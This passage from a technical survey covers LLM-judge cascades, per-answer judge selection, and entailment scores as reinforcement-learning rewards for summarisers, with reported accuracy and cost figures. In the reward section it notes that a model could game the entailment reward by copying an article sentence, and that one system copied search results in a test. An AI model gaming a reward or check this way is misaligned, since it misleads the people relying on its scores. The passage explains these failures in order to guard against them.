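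Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, had better results with the same two models. Their cascades chose the better of two responses instead of checking whether a source supported a claim. They tested one cascade on 1,610 new pairs, with the threshold fixed in advance. It sent 31% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost. In a live run on 510 of the pairs, its median response time was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for GPT-6 Astra.

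They then tried two new sets of pairs, on which Jev alone was 14 points behind GPT-6 Astra. Using 100 labelled examples from each set, they chose thresholds based on a cautious estimate of the cascade's accuracy instead of the most likely one. The cascade sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6 Astra and matched its accuracy, but saved only a quarter of the cost. A cascade can improve accuracy more when the stronger model is clearly better, as it was here, than when the two models are almost tied, as they were on Do Rosario and Atef's claims.

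*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that cascades with thresholds chosen on separate data were less accurate than the best single judge in seven of nine comparisons. But when the aim was only to match the best LLM judge, the cascades cost less than half as much in seven.

The expensive model may not be necessary. Liu and colleagues built cascades from decision models alone, starting with the most accurate and passing the cases it was least confident about to the next. On RAGTruth, this reached a balanced accuracy of 84.6%, compared with 82.7% for the LLM gpt-6-sol. On RAGTruth and the two types of factual error, the cascades cost 1% to 3% as much as gpt-6-sol and took about a fifth of the time. Liu and colleagues used the test items to choose the models, their order and the share of cases passed on. Choosing the share on separate items lowered accuracy by at most about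 half a point, but they didn't repeat this check for the models or their order.

### Choosing judges for each answer

The method in *Who Judges the Judge?*, called LLM Jury-on-Demand, selects judges before any of them has given a verdict. Li, Wang and colleagues started with ten LLMs and measured features of each text, including its length, readability, named entities and embedding. For each judge, they trained a model to predict from these features how likely the judge's score was to be close to a human rating. The system picks the K judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights their scores:

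final score = Σᵢ rᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ rᵢ

Here sᵢ is a judge's score and rᵢ its predicted reliability. If judges with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 give scores of 3 and 2, the result is (2.7 + 1.2) / 1.5 = 2.6.

The jury's scores for the groundedness of RAG answers had a Kendall correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge, 0.58 for a plain average of all ten judges, and 0.65 for a regression with fixed weights. The regression therefore achieved most of the improvement over the plain average without choosing judges for each answer. The jury's advantage over the best single judge ranged from 0.12 on the ASQA dataset to 0.01 on QASPER.

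The jury became less accurate as answers got longer, because all the judges did. Longer answers were more often only partly grounded, and partial support is harder to rate than complete support or none. The method also needs human ratings for training, and what it learned carried over only partly to new subject areas.

### Using entailment as a training reward

A developer can also train a model to write texts that score higher. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes a 2018 summariser trained with the entailment score of its summaries as a reward.

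In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) tested it on a much larger model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes texts, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to write texts like those that received high rewards. The reward was log P(entailment), with the news article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. Because of the logarithm, raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the reward far more than raising it from 0.9 to 0.99.

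Such a reward doesn't require a summary to be useful. A model could earn nearly the maximum by copying one sentence from the article, much as the system that copied search results did in the ALCE test. Roit and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the original summariser. Each token earns

(1 − α) × entailment reward + α × log(π₀ / π)

where π₀ is the probability that the original model gives the token and π is the probability that the current model gives it. The entailment reward is 0 for every token except the one that ends the summary. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the second logarithm is −1.4, so the token must help the entailment score enough to make up for it. A larger α holds the model closer to its starting point.

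They tested two settings on XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries. Human raters judged summaries of 100 articles:

| | Original model | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the NLI model used for the reward | 64% | 95% | 83% |
| Supported, according to human raters | 27% | 57% | 39% |
| Contains the important content, according to human raters | 62% | 78% | 71% |
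| Share of words that also occur in the article | 69% | 75% | 72% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |

The improvement was real, since the share of summaries that people judged to be supported rose about as much as the share the NLI model accepted. But the NLI model accepted far too many summaries both before and after training. When it accepted 95% of summaries, people still found something unsupported in 43%. They were strict, because they had been told to answer "no" for any slight deviation.

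The summaries also became shorter and copied more from the article. These changes were smaller with α = 0.2, but that version also chose its words less randomly, so α may not be the only cause. Shortening did no visible harm here, perhaps because the original model had learned to add details that the articles didn't support. Shortening would be riskier for answers that have to contain several facts, and a developer could counter it by adding claim recall to the reward.

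Selecting training examples by score similarly pushes a system towards higher scores. Roit and colleagues also trained a summariser only on the 60% of examples that the NLI model accepted. The NLI model's figure rose from 64% to 75%, but the human figure rose only from 27% to 31%, a rise within the margin of error.

Even choosing the highest-scoring of several answers inflates the score. Suppose an LLM writes ten equally good answers and a checker's scores for them vary at random around the same value, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will be about 0.15 above that value on average, although the chosen answer is no better than the rest.

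After training or selecting with one checker, it is therefore safer to measure the result with another. Roit and colleagues used the question-based metric Q², whose average rose from 41 to 55 with α = 0.1. Because Q² also contains an NLI model, it could share some of the first checker's mistakes, so the human ratings are stronger evidence.
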